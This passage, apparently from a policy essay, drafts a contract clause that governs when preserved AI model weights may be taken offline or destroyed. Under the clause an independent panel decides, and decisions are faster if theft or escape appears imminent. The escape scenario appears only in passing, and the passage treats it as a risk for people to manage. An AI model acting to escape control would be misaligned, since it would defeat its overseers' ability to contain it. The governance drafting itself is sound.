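The trust company should not decide alone either, since its job is to preserve the weights and it may know little about weapons or computer security. A court could decide, but it might be too slow and would need expert advice. The independent security panel suggested earlier for the custodian's copy is a better choice, if it can act quickly and has no financial interest in the result. The contract can also separate isolating the weights, which the buyer can reverse, from destroying them, which it cannot:

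> **Safety exception.** An owner of the weights that reasonably believes they pose a serious risk of mass harm may immediately take every copy offline, and must then notify the holder. Nobody may destroy the last usable copy unless the law requires it or two of the three Schedule 6 panel members find that secure offline storage would leave an unacceptable risk. The holder and the owner each appoint one member, and the outside body named in that schedule appoints the third. The panel must decide within seven days, or within 24 hours if theft or escape appears imminent. It must not treat storage costs or commercial secrecy as reasons to destroy the weights, or treat this promise as a reason to keep them. Destruction under this clause does not cancel any payment.

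The words about "this promise" address Häggström's concern about distorted judgement. The contract would determine who decides and what happens in the meantime, but the panel would assess the danger as if nobody had promised anything. The custodian would also have to accept the clause, or its copy would survive a decision to destroy the weights. The panel could order offline storage for a fixed period and then review that order, which would give researchers time to study the model before anyone made an irreversible choice.
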